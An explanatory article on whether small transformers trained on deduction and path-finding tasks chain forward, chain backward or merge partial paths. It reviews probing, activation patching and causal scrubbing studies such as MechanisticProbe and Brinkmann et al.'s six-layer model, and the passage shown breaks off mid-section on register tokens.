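# Forward chaining and backward chaining in transformers that solve deduction and path-finding tasks

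## Forward chaining, backward chaining and the reference reasoning tree

Forward chaining and backward chaining are two ways of drawing conclusions from if-then rules. Forward chaining starts with the known facts and applies rules until it derives the wanted conclusion. Backward chaining starts with the wanted conclusion and looks for rules that would establish it, then for rules that would establish their conditions, until it reaches known facts. Both come from symbolic artificial intelligence, the older branch of the field, in which people write the rules and the procedure for applying them by hand.

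Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, learn their procedures in training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's answers match the training answers. Training doesn't specify the method, so a transformer that solves deduction problems might be using forward chaining, backward chaining, something else, or no real deduction at all. Researchers who examined the internals of small trained transformers have found some that work backward from the goal to the start, and others that join partial paths from every point at once. Evaluators, however, often compare the model with a single derivation, written from facts to conclusion.

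### A proof is a path

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) gives a small example about an animal called Alice. If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded and has fur. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. If she has fur, she sheds. Birds are also warm-blooded. The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal.

Draw each statement as a node and each rule as an arrow from its "if" part to its "then" part, and the result is a directed graph. The proof is the path from "mammal" to "warm-blooded" to "can shiver". Every arrow along it is one use of modus ponens, the inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". It works in the other direction as well: any path that starts at a known fact is a valid proof of the node where it ends. So looking for a proof and looking for a path are the same problem, provided that every rule has a single premise.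 (A rule such as "if it croaks and eats flies, it is a frog" does not fit on one arrow, because standing at one of its premises is not enough.)

Saparov and colleagues ask their model only for the next step, which here is "warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" is just as true and easy to derive, but it leads only to the conclusion that Alice sheds. The difficulty is choosing a valid step that leads to the goal. The researchers also trained models on sentences with invented words ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus") instead of numbered nodes. Training went much the same way, and the models again had more trouble as the graphs grew.

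### Searching a ten-node tree

A slightly larger graph shows how the procedures differ. The root is A, the goal is H, and the model must name the first step from A, which is either B or C.

```
A --> B --> D --> G --> H   (goal)
|     |
|     +---> E
|
+---> C --> F --> I --> J
```

The correct derivation is A→B→D→G→H. Nothing next to A gives this away. Both branches go equally deep, and H is four edges off.

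Textbook forward chaining finds a rule whose "if" part is already known, adds the "then" part to the known facts, and repeats. On a graph, this means searching outward from A along the arrows, one level at a time. The goal is to choose the first step from A towards H. Every node in a tree is reachable from the root, so reaching H doesn't show which first step is correct. The search must therefore label each node with the first branch that led there.

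| Level | Nodes reached, with first branch in brackets |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | B (B), C (C) |
| 2 | D (B), E (B), F (C) |
| 3 | G (B), I (C) |
| 4 | H (B), J (C) |

At level 4 the goal appears with the label B, and B is the answer. By then the search has also gone down the whole C branch.

Backward chaining looks for a rule whose "then" part matches the goal, and makes that rule's "if" part the new goal. Only one arrow ends in H, and it comes from G. The arrow into G comes from D, the one into D from B, and the one into B from A, where the search stops. The search used four of the nine edges, needed no labels or choices, and never reached E or the C branch. Backward chaining reverses the order in which the search finds the steps, but the logic still runs from "if" to "then" and the finished proof reads the same.

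How much this saves depends on the shape of the graph. If every node has b children and the goal lies k levels down, forward search reaches about b^k nodes at the last level, while backward search passes through k. With two children per node and ten levels, that is 1,024 nodes against ten. *More Sophisticated Search*, a chapter section of the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, recommends searching in the direction with the smaller branching factor. It notes that backward search requires a way to find a node's predecessors, which a plain list of edges provides. Lecture notes from Middlesex University similarly recommend searching backward when a few starting points lead to many conclusions, and forward when many starting points lead to few. Paths converge slightly even in the Alice graph, where two arrows end in "warm-blooded" and a backward search has to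 try "bird" as well as "mammal".

Treitel and Genesereth (1986), in *Choosing Directions for Rules*, point out that a fact derived forward and stored in a rule system may serve many later questions, or none. Working backward can take little computation because the question narrows the search, but it can take a lot when several rules could yield the goal and the facts support only one of them. They found that the most efficient arrangement often runs some rules forward and others backward. This literature treats the choice of direction as a question of efficiency, not correctness.

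Other methods start in more than one place. Bidirectional search works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. With equal branching both ways, it visits about 2b^(k/2) nodes instead of b^k. Island-driven search picks intermediate points that the path should pass through, finds the pieces between them separately, and joins them. Parallel search, the third procedure that matters for transformers, starts from every node. Each node has a reachable set, which contains the nodes that can be reached from it within some number of steps. In every round, the sets of the nodes already in that set are added to it. In the ten-node tree, B starts with {D, E} and has {D, E, G} after one round. After another round, B has {D, E, G, H} and C has {F, I, J}, so the answer is B because its set contains H.

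The distance covered doubles each round, from one step to two to four, so a goal ten levels down takes four rounds of merging, while searching one level at a time in either direction takes ten. Merging also does a lot of work on nodes that are irrelevant to the question, such as working out what F can reach. This extra work would usually make it a poor choice on a machine that does one thing at a time, but it seems a better choice for a transformer, which computes at all its positions simultaneously.

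### One correct path, several correct procedures

The reference reasoning tree is the derivation an evaluator writes down as correct, here A→B→D→G→H. It is a chain when each rule has a single premise, but it is called a tree because it branches when a rule needs several. The ten-node graph is also a tree, but it differs from the reference reasoning tree because it includes E and the whole C branch. A statement's height is its level in the reference reasoning tree, so the given statement A has height 0, B has height 1, and so on up to H at height 4.

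A tree has exactly one path from the root to any node, so there is exactly one correct derivation. The model can find it in more than one way, and doesn't have to establish B, then D, then G, in order of height. The three procedures just traced all end in B, and if the model then writes out the full path, all three produce the same five letters in the same order.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, make a similar point about training data. Because the path between two nodes of a tree is unique, the examples are the same whichever search algorithm generates them. They contain only the problem and the path, so the model has to learn a search procedure without one to copy. A perfect score on unseen trees doesn't show which procedure it learned either, and finding out requires examining the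 model's computation.

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Brinkmann and colleagues write each edge as two tokens, source then target, and end the prompt with the goal and the root. Not counting separators, the prompt for the ten-node tree is eighteen edge tokens followed by H and A. The model should output B next.

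Every token position holds a vector, a list of numbers, which the network passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to it:

x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

Here x_i^ℓ is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Since layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call it the residual stream, and it can carry several pieces of information at once. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights to the positions in the row and copies in a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, this amounts to a lookup, such as finding the edge that ends in H and fetching the name of its source. After the last layer, the network converts the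 vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest score.

Many transformers, including that of Brinkmann and colleagues, have a causal mask, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the edges come before the goal in the prompt, the network has no information about the goal when it computes at the edge positions. Work that depends on the goal has to happen at the goal token or after it. Saparov and colleagues left the mask out of their model because their edges come in random order and it helps if every token can attend to every other.

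A forward pass is one run through all the layers, producing one output token. The term is unrelated to forward chaining, and a network can chain backward during a forward pass. Each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, so a six-layer network, the depth used in both studies, gets at most six sequential rounds of attention. Writing steps out, as in chain-of-thought prompting, loosens this limit because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. This does not help with the first token, because the model has to do the search needed to choose B over C before it writes anything. The experimenters want to identify this hidden search.

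### Probes, patching and scrubbing

Researchers mostly use three methods. The simplest is the linear probe. The experimenter records the model's internal activations on many inputs and trains a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict some fact from them, such as whether the edge D→G is stored at a given position after layer one. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the information is present and easy to read off. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

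Activation patching intervenes on a model by replacing a component's activation in one run with the same component's activation from another. For example, the activation could be saved from a run on the ten-node tree with goal H, where the answer is B, and inserted into a run on the same tree with goal J, where the answer is C. The usual measure is the logit difference, here Logit(B) − Logit(C). If the swap raises this difference, the component carries something that matters for the choice, although the test doesn't show exactly what.

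Causal scrubbing turns the guess into something that can fail. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by an AI safety organisation, set out the method. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain attention head writes down the node two edges above the goal. In the ten-node tree that node is D. Take a different tree, with other edges, in which the node two above the goal also happens to be D, and swap that tree's activation in. If the hypothesis is right, the two activations mean the same thing and the model should carry on as before. The standard score is the share of performance that survives:

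(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L stands for loss, the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed the loss after the swaps, and L_random the loss of a baseline that ignores the problem. A score of 1 means that the swaps did not raise the loss, and 0 means that the scrubbed model does no better than the baseline. Brinkmann and colleagues' baseline gives equal scores to all 35 tokens in their vocabulary, so its loss is ln 35, about 3.56. If, hypothetically, the intact model had a loss of 0.05 and the scrubbed one 0.40, the score would be 0.90. Redwood Research instead shuffled the labels to get a baseline when testing a model that checks parentheses, so percentages from different papers are not exactly comparable.

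Setting activations to zero would be easier, but Redwood Research borrows them from another input because zeros may put the network in a state it never meets in normal use. A drop in performance could then come from the unusual state alone. Plausible explanations can score poorly on this test. Redwood Research tried it on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed last time. The simple account of how these heads work recovered only 35% of performance, and it took several amendments to reach 86%. One of the method's developers later commented under the post that, in his view, nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of what happens in a non-toy model. His comment is a reason for caution when the evidence comes from networks with six layers.

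A false or incomplete hypothesis can also pass the test, as Redwood Research concedes, and the method cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. The second weakness matters for forward and backward chaining. D lies two edges above the goal and two edges below the root. If every test problem had a path of four edges, "two up from the goal" and "two down from the root, on the correct path" would describe the same node every time, and swapping could not show which description fits the head. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs trees with paths of different lengths.

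## Recovering a reasoning tree from attention patterns

One way to check a model's reasoning is to write down the correct derivation and then look for it in the model's internals. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li et al., 2023) does this with a method called MechanisticProbe. It tests whether language models solve multi-step problems by reasoning or by recalling memorised answers, and it counts a match with the reference reasoning tree as evidence of reasoning. The paper studies GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, and it predates the studies that traced search through six-layer transformers. It is still the clearest example of judging a model against a single tree, because every label the probe learns from comes from that tree.

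### Three tasks and their trees

The simplest task is to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8. The reference tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the k-th smallest as its root. For example, if k is 3 and the three smallest numbers are 4, 9 and 15, then 4 and 9 have height 0 and the answer, 15, has height 1.

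The researchers tested LLaMA on two tasks in English. ProofWriter is a dataset of small invented theories containing facts ("Erin is cold") and rules ("If someone is cold then they are rough"). The model must decide whether a further statement is true or false. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of multiple-choice questions from middle-school science exams, and about a thousand of the questions have annotated trees. For both tasks, the researchers gave LLaMA four worked examples in the prompt. For ProofWriter, they also tested a fine-tuned version.

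A ProofWriter prompt contains both facts and rules, but the tree puts a fact at height 0 and the rule that uses it at height 1. Every tree in the study has only one node at each height above 0, so knowing which statements belong to a tree, and at what heights, is enough to draw it.

### How the probe works

For a prompt of 100 tokens, LLaMA has millions of attention weights, far too many for a simple classifier. Hou and colleagues kept only the weights from the last position to the others, because the model's answer comes from the vector at the last position. They then averaged these weights over all the heads in each layer. For GPT-2, which has twelve layers, this leaves twelve values for each number in the list.

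Statements in LLaMA's prompts span several tokens, so the researchers averaged attention over each statement's tokens and took the maximum over all the question's tokens, instead of using only the last one. They also discarded layers whose attention LLaMA did not need. With four examples in the prompt, this removed the top 13 of 32 layers for ProofWriter and the top 15 for ARC.

The remaining problem splits in two:

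P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

G is the reference tree, V is the set of statements in it, and A is the reduced attention. One classifier predicts whether a statement is used, and another predicts the height of each statement that is actually used. Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store labelled examples and give a new example the most common label among the stored ones closest to it. The researchers wanted a classifier too simple to learn the reasoning task by itself.

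They measured each classifier with macro F1. F1 combines precision (how many of the statements labelled "used" really are) with recall (how many of the used statements the classifier finds), and the macro version averages the F1 of every class. Finally, they compared the result with what the same classifier achieves on the attention of a randomly initialised model:

S_P1 = (F1_used − F1_used,random) / (1 − F1_used,random)

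S_P2 = (F1_height − F1_height,random) / (1 − F1_height,random)

S_P1 is a selection score and S_P2 is a height score. A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than a random network's, and a score of 1 means the classifier makes no mistakes. For k = 2, the F1 for selection was 0.968 on fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.486 on the random network, so the selection score is (0.968 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486), or about 0.94.

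The random baseline is low because most statements are unused. For k = 1, a classifier that labels all 16 numbers "unused" gets an F1 of 0.97 on the unused class and 0 on the used class. The average is 0.48, the same as the random network's score.

### Scores on numbers, proofs and science questions

| Model and task | Accuracy | Selection score (S_P1) | Height score (S_P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, k = 2 | 99% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
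| GPT-2, fine-tuned, k = 8 | 91% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned, k = 8 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 100% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA, ARC, tree of depth 1 | 56% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

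Fine-tuned GPT-2 scores high on both measures, and GPT-2 without fine-tuning, which cannot do the task, scores low. Hou and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model follows the reasoning tree.

The LLaMA results are harder to interpret, because higher accuracy doesn't always accompany a higher selection score. With 24 statements in the prompt, fine-tuned LLaMA answers every ProofWriter question correctly, yet its selection score is 0.17. On ARC, the selection score is 0.97, but the model answers little more than half the questions correctly. On ProofWriter questions of depth 0, which need the right statement but no further step, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 82% to 100% while the selection score fell from 0.57 to 0.49. A low selection score evidently doesn't mean that the model fails to use the right statements.

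To see where in the network the tree appears, the researchers recomputed the scores using only the layers up to a given point. In GPT-2, the selection score was high within the first few layers, but the height score was not high until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA, the selection score levelled off at layer 2, while the height score kept rising until the middle layers. On ProofWriter, statements at height 0 became identifiable at layer 2 and statements at height 1 later. The researchers took this to mean that the models first pick out the useful statements and then reason over them step by step.

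On longer lists, with 64 numbers and k up to 32, GPT-2's accuracy fell to about 15%. The selection score stayed above 0.3, while the height score dropped to 0 at around k = 20. The researchers interpret this result, too, as two steps in sequence, with the later one failing first. But in this task the number at height 1 is the answer itself. If a model outputs a number by attending to it and copying it, its height score will be high when it answers correctly and will fall when it starts choosing wrong numbers, whatever procedure it uses to choose them.

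### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Attention might contain the tree by accident, so Hou and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2 and measured the effect on accuracy. They sorted the heads by entropy, which is low when attention concentrates on a few items. Some heads concentrate on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, and others on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank reduced accuracy sharply. Removing 40% of the heads, starting with those most focused on position, made little difference, and for k = 1 the model stayed accurate even with 90% removed.

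The researchers infer a causal link between the probe scores and performance. The pruning test shows that GPT-2 needs the heads that respond to number size, but any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so the result isn't evidence for the reference tree over another correct procedure. The test also covered only GPT-2 and the number task.

The evidence for LLaMA is correlational. The researchers drew 2,048 random groups of 64 to 128 ProofWriter examples and computed accuracy and both scores for each group. Accuracy correlated at about 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. Prompt length may partly explain the substantial correlation with the height score. Prompts with more statements have lower accuracy and lower height scores, so a group with many short prompts would do well on both. The paper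 does not report a correlation with prompt length held fixed.

They also negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high.

### The problems left out

According to the appendices, the researchers removed ProofWriter examples whose trees contained loops, examples annotated with more than one tree, and a few with wrong depth labels. For the main analysis, they kept only trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data.

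They give the reason with an example. The facts and rules are:

- Erin is cold.
- If someone is cold then they are rough.
- If someone is rough then they are white.

In one example, the question is whether Erin is white. The annotated tree starts from "Erin is cold", derives that she is rough, and then that she is white. A model could instead combine the two rules into "if someone is cold then they are white" and apply that to Erin. Both derivations are correct, and Hou and colleagues write that "we do not know which one the LM uses".

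The exclusion is reasonable for a method that needs one label per statement, but it removes the problems on which the procedures differ most. Path merging would combine the two rules first, while backward chaining would start with the rule about being white. With a single fact and a single rule, there is nothing to merge, and forward and backward chaining differ only in which statement the model uses first. The researchers did not apply this restriction to ARC, where they also scored trees of depth 2 and got a height score of 0.53.

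### What a high or low score can mean

The published experiments do not compare models with known procedures, so the following points are an analysis of how the method works, not reported findings.

A backward chainer could get a perfect height score. Take the fact "Erin is cold", the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough", and the question whether Erin is rough. Suppose one two-layer model looks up the fact first and another looks up the rule first. Their attention from the question might look like this, with invented numbers:

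| | Fact (height 0), layers 1 and 2 | Rule (height 1), layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward chainer | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Backward chainer | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.1 |

The probe stores labelled examples from the model under test. In these examples, early attention corresponds to height 0 for the forward chainer and height 1 for the backward chainer. The classifier needs only a consistent difference between the heights, so it labels every statement correctly for both models, and both get a height score of 1.

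That difference might have nothing to do with the proof. In a ProofWriter tree of depth 1, going by the example about Erin, height 0 means a fact and height 1 means a rule. If a model attends differently to facts and rules for any reason, the classifier can use that to predict height. With only two statements in the prompt, even the randomly initialised LLaMA yielded perfect height labels, so some surface difference such as length or position must have been enough. (The normalised score is then 0 divided by 0, although the results list it as 100.) With more statements the random network's F1 fell to around 0.5, which rules out equally crude cues there, but a trained model could still be responding to "if" and "then". Running the height classifier on unused facts and rules would show whether it does more than distinguish facts from rules.

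The layer-by-layer curves show more about the order of reasoning than the final scores do. In a backward chainer, the rule should become identifiable before the fact, but in LLaMA the fact became identifiable first. This is only weak evidence against backward chaining at the question tokens, because early layers could pick out the fact by matching the name Erin, which also appears in the question.

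A correct model can also score low. Suppose LLaMA combines the two rules about Erin at the position of the second rule, before it reaches the question. The question tokens then need to attend only to the fact and the second rule's position, and the probe would count the first rule as unused even though it contributed to the answer. Models do compute at positions other than the last token. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained on paths of up to 15 steps. When a path has more steps than the network has layers, backward chaining at the last position can't cover it, and the model merges partial paths in its last layers. These partial paths can be stored at register tokens, positions whose own content the model doesn't need.

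Hou and colleagues checked whether the last token is representative by looking at attention from every position in fine-tuned GPT-2, with k = 2 and the two relevant numbers always in the same places. They saw the same two stages. They ran this check only on the number task, not on the proofs, where combining statements early would be useful.

The researchers decided against tracing attention through successive layers, which would follow information from the first rule to the second and on to the question, because the first token comes to dominate in a deep causal model. They prove, for a simplified model with one head per layer, that the first token's share of the final vector is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of layers and ε is the smallest attention weight. If ε is 0.1 and L is 32, this lower bound is about 97%. But in a 100-token prompt ε cannot exceed 0.01, so the bound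 for the same number of layers is at most 28%, and the proof is a weaker reason to abandon tracing than it first appears.

Averaging over heads can also hide the relevant signal, which Hou and colleagues list as a limitation. If one of GPT-2's twelve heads puts 0.9 of its attention on a statement and the others ignore it, the average is 0.075. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) shows that this problem matters in newer models. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, specific heads in the middle layers link tokens that describe edges from the same source node, matching the structure of the graph in the prompt. But most of the attention goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content, and this dilutes the graph pattern. The low selection scores of the fully accurate LLaMA could come from such dilution, computation at other positions, or both.

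### Later methods

Later methods mostly read hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream, instead of attention weights. They can recover graphs in which steps branch and rejoin, but several still take a step's depth from one annotated solution.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, specified less of the reasoning in advance. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems, where some quantities depend on others, and accepted any order in which each quantity is computed after the ones it needs. Their probes test whether a quantity is necessary for the answer, whether the model could compute it next, and which quantities depend on which. These labels don't impose a single sequence, because the model may be able to compute any of several quantities next.

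The model had worked out the necessary quantities before it wrote anything. Before the question appeared, it had also worked out, with good accuracy, which quantities depend on which, including pairs that no solution needs. Backward chaining cannot produce that information because it starts from a goal, and the model had not yet been given one.

These probes require a good deal of training. A companion paper on learning from mistakes, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), explains that the original model stays frozen while a linear output layer and a small adjustment to the input embeddings are trained on the probing task. On the easier dataset, training the probe took half as many tokens as the original training. The paper therefore adds a version that uses far fewer examples but has more trainable parameters.

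*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to MechanisticProbe. In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), one conclusion can serve several later steps. A chain with one statement per height cannot represent the reasoning in one of the paper's ProofWriter problems, where "Fiona is nice" follows from "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is red" together, and "Fiona is red" itself depends on a longer chain that starts from "Fiona is green".

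For each statement in the annotated proof, the researchers gave the model the theory followed by that statement and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. Linear probes then predicted how deep the statement lies in the proof, how far apart two statements are, and whether an edge joins them. In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions were best around layer 25 of 40. The predictions were much worse without the theory and failed almost completely with shuffled labels. In one example, the reconstruction recovered five of the six edges.

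The arrows in the reconstructed tree don't show whether the model chains forward or backward. The edge probe ignores direction, and the reconstruction points every edge from the statement with the lower predicted depth to the one with the higher. The depth labels come from the annotated proof, which runs from premises to conclusion, so the arrows would point the same way for a model that worked backward. The basic test also supplies the theory and one statement but not the question, so backward chaining has no goal to start from. In later layers, deeper statements did become easier to place, as one might expect from forward chaining. But the input to each run includes the intermediate conclusion as text, so the model need not have derived it from the earlier ones in sequence.

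Zhong and colleagues also nudged Qwen3-4B's hidden states, while it was writing out its reasoning, towards values that the probes associate with the annotated graph. On problems the model had originally got wrong, correct attempts rose from 47 to as many as 73 out of 363. Accuracy barely changed on problems it had originally got right. This is better causal evidence than the head-pruning test because the nudge targets the graph itself. However, the main comparison is with no nudge, so the experiment doesn't show whether nudging towards a different valid proof would have worked as well.

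In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the path between two nodes of a small binary tree and read the hidden states at the tokens of the written answer. Linear probes recovered the nodes' depths and the distances between them. The distance probes still worked on deeper trees than those in their training data, but predicted depth correlated with true depth only at about 0.2 to 0.3. Removing the directions that the probes use cut accuracy about as much as removing the same number of leading components of the model's activations. These results don't show which end the search started from, because the model has already found the path by the time it writes the answer, and the probes measure the shape of the given tree, which is the same in either case.

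*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual caution about probes also applies to models that carry out intermediate steps as internal vectors instead of text. On arithmetic problems, a model fine-tuned only on written steps had moderately decodable structure in those vectors, though it was never trained to use them. The paper treats the amount of attention to such vectors as another pattern that can appear without explaining the answer.

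Circuit tracing can build a graph without a reference order. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer transformers to find paths, then trained replacement components that break each layer's computation into more readable features. They traced the contributions of these features back from an output token to produce an attribution graph. For the path 4→5→7, the graph for the prediction of 5 shows the model merging the edges 4→5 and 5→7. *GraphGhost* (2025) applies circuit tracing to the same kind of problem and also finds neighbouring nodes merging in the middle layers.

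Dai and colleagues use the correct answer to score these graphs, counting how many of the traced tokens are relevant to the prediction, but they don't require the tokens to appear in any particular order. Some of what they trace is recalled from training, because the training problems are all pieces of one larger graph and the models learn its edges well enough to name a node's neighbours from the node alone. The path from 4 to 7 is also too short to show the direction of the search, since its two edges meet at 5 whether the search starts from 4 or 7.

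## Backward chaining from the goal, one level per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues used trees with paths of up to 15 edges, long enough to show where a search starts and how far it gets in each layer. Their model chains backward from the goal, climbing one level per layer. Its six layers are too few to climb the longer paths this way. On those, it also joins pieces of path that it has stored elsewhere and, as a heuristic, favors children that have children of their own.

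### The model and its training data

Each problem is a binary tree, in which a node has at most two children. It has 16 nodes, numbered 0 to 15, and so 15 edges. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. In training, the prompt lists the edges in random order. With the edges sorted so that those nearest the leaves come first, the prompt for the ten-node tree used earlier would be:

```
G→H, I→J, D→G, F→I, B→D, B→E, C→F, A→B, A→C | H : A
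```

The vocabulary has two tokens for each node, one for when it is the source of an edge and one for when it is the target. With three punctuation marks, this makes 35 tokens.

The transformer has six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 numbers per position, and 1.2 million parameters. With a single head, each position can do roughly one lookup per layer, which makes the computation easier to follow. Training on 150,000 trees took less than a day on one graphics card. The paper reports 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 unseen trees, counting an answer as correct only if the whole path is right.

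The model can't have memorised its way to this score. Even if mirror images count as the same tree, there are about 3 × 10^17 labelled binary trees with 16 nodes, some two trillion times the number in the training set. (The formula in the paper counts mirror images separately and gives about 2 × 10^20.)

### Layer 1 joins the edges and copies the goal

An edge such as D→G takes up two positions in the prompt, and a lookup is easier if one position holds both ends. At each target token, the head in layer 1 attends to the source token just before it and copies that token's information into the target's position, so the position of G now also holds D. The head can't copy G into D's position because the causal mask prevents D from attending to later tokens.

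At the positions after the goal, the same head attends to the goal and copies it to those positions. They include the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its first step, and every path token it writes afterwards.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes on 8,000 examples to test for both kinds of copying, and evaluated them on another 8,000:

| Information | Position | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
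|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends of an edge | Source token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Both ends of an edge | Target token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Path tokens | 0.03 | 1.00 |

An earlier hackathon project by two of the same researchers gives causal evidence that the goal is copied to later positions. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer model on the same kind of task and patched the vector at the goal's position. The patch had a large effect on the output before the first layer but little effect after it, presumably because the later positions already had their copy.

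### Climbing from H to A

From layer 2 on, the heads can act as deduction heads, which take the node most recently reached, find the edge that ends in it, and copy in that edge's source. Brinkmann and colleagues write the pattern as [A][B] … [B] → [A]. An induction head does the reverse and continues a later [A] with [B].

On the ten-node tree, with goal H and root A, an idealised trace at the last position runs as follows:

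| Layer | What the head finds | Nodes at the last position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, H | A, H |
| 2 | The edge G→H | A, H, G |
| 3 | The edge D→G | A, H, G, D |
| 4 | The edge B→D | A, H, G, D, B |
| 5 | The edge A→B | The same, with the root now reached |
| 6 | Nothing further to climb | The same |

A is present from the start because the last token of the prompt is the root. The search visits the nodes in order of decreasing height, from 4 down to 0, which is the reverse of the order in the reference reasoning tree.

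A model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 levels, because layer 1 does the preparation. A six-layer model can therefore climb up to five levels, one more than this tree needs. The researchers observed that when the root is only four steps from the goal, the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head. Sheshadri and colleagues guessed from attention patterns in the earlier model that the feed-forward networks detect when the climb is complete.

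The vector at the last position also holds H, G and D, so the model still has to select B as its output. The experiments don't establish how it does this. It may combine the climb with another mechanism, described below, that raises the scores of the current node's children. The children of A are B and C, and the climb reached G, D and B, so only B is in both groups.

After writing B, the model runs again. The position of B has its own copy of the goal, so the climb restarts from H, with three edges to cover instead of four. The search gets shorter with every token. On a path of nine edges, the model is more than five edges from the goal only when it chooses the first four output tokens.

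*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a later theoretical paper, splits the problem in the same way. It studies path-finding in trees with a one-layer transformer and defines forward reasoning as finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it. This shows that the two stages fit the task naturally, but it isn't independent evidence that a trained model tends to use them, because they are part of the definition.

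### Testing the climb

For layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues could check the mechanism directly from the weights. They computed the matrix

M = (MLP(W_OV W_E) + W_OV W_E) · W_QK · W_Eᵀ

W_E contains the token embeddings, W_OV describes what the layer 1 head writes when it copies a token, and MLP is the feed-forward network of layer 1. The bracketed expression is therefore the information about the goal at the last position after layer 1. W_QK belongs to layer 2 and determines which pairs of vectors produce high attention. A large entry in M means that a copied goal makes the layer 2 head attend to a particular target token, and the entries confirm that the head attends to the target matching the goal.

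This calculation becomes intractable in higher layers, because the heads there also affect each other through the feed-forward networks. So the evidence for layers 3 to 6 comes mainly from causal scrubbing, which tests the hypothesis that the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal into the last position. For example, in the ten-node tree, the head in layer 3 should write D, so its output should be interchangeable with its output on another tree that has D two edges above the goal.

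For paths of up to five edges, the swaps preserved close to 100% of performance. This result also helps distinguish "two up from the goal" from "two down from the root". The matching condition concerns only the distance from the goal, so D may be at a different depth in the second tree. A head that counted levels down from the root would then write the wrong node after the swap.

However, because the researchers swapped the outputs of individual heads, a head that contributed nothing would also score 100%, whatever the researchers hypothesized about it. The attention patterns make this unlikely to explain the results in general. In the published examples, the last position attends to the edge into the goal, then to the edge above it, and so on, as backward chaining requires.

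On paths longer than five edges, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do. But swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the model confidently wrong. This is worse than giving every token the same score, so the recovery was below zero. What those two heads do on long paths therefore depends on more than the node at the expected height.

### Register tokens and merged subpaths

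On a long path, the model runs out of layers before it can finish backward chaining from the goal. But it applies the same weights at every position in the prompt, and many positions are not otherwise needed after layer 1. Commas carry no useful information, and a source token becomes redundant once the target token next to it holds a copy. The model uses some of these positions as register tokens.

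In layer 1, the head copies a node from the edge list into each register. Brinkmann and colleagues call this node a subgoal. The heads in the following layers climb from each subgoal just as they climb from the goal at the last position. The climbs from the subgoals happen in parallel and don't use the real goal, which comes later in the prompt.

Suppose the correct path is R→S→T→U→V→W→X→Y→Z, with a wrong branch leaving R. The root is eight edges from the goal, too far for five climbs. If one register happens to start from W, the two positions might develop like this:

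| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last position | Z | Z, Y, X, W |
| Register | W | W, V, U, T |

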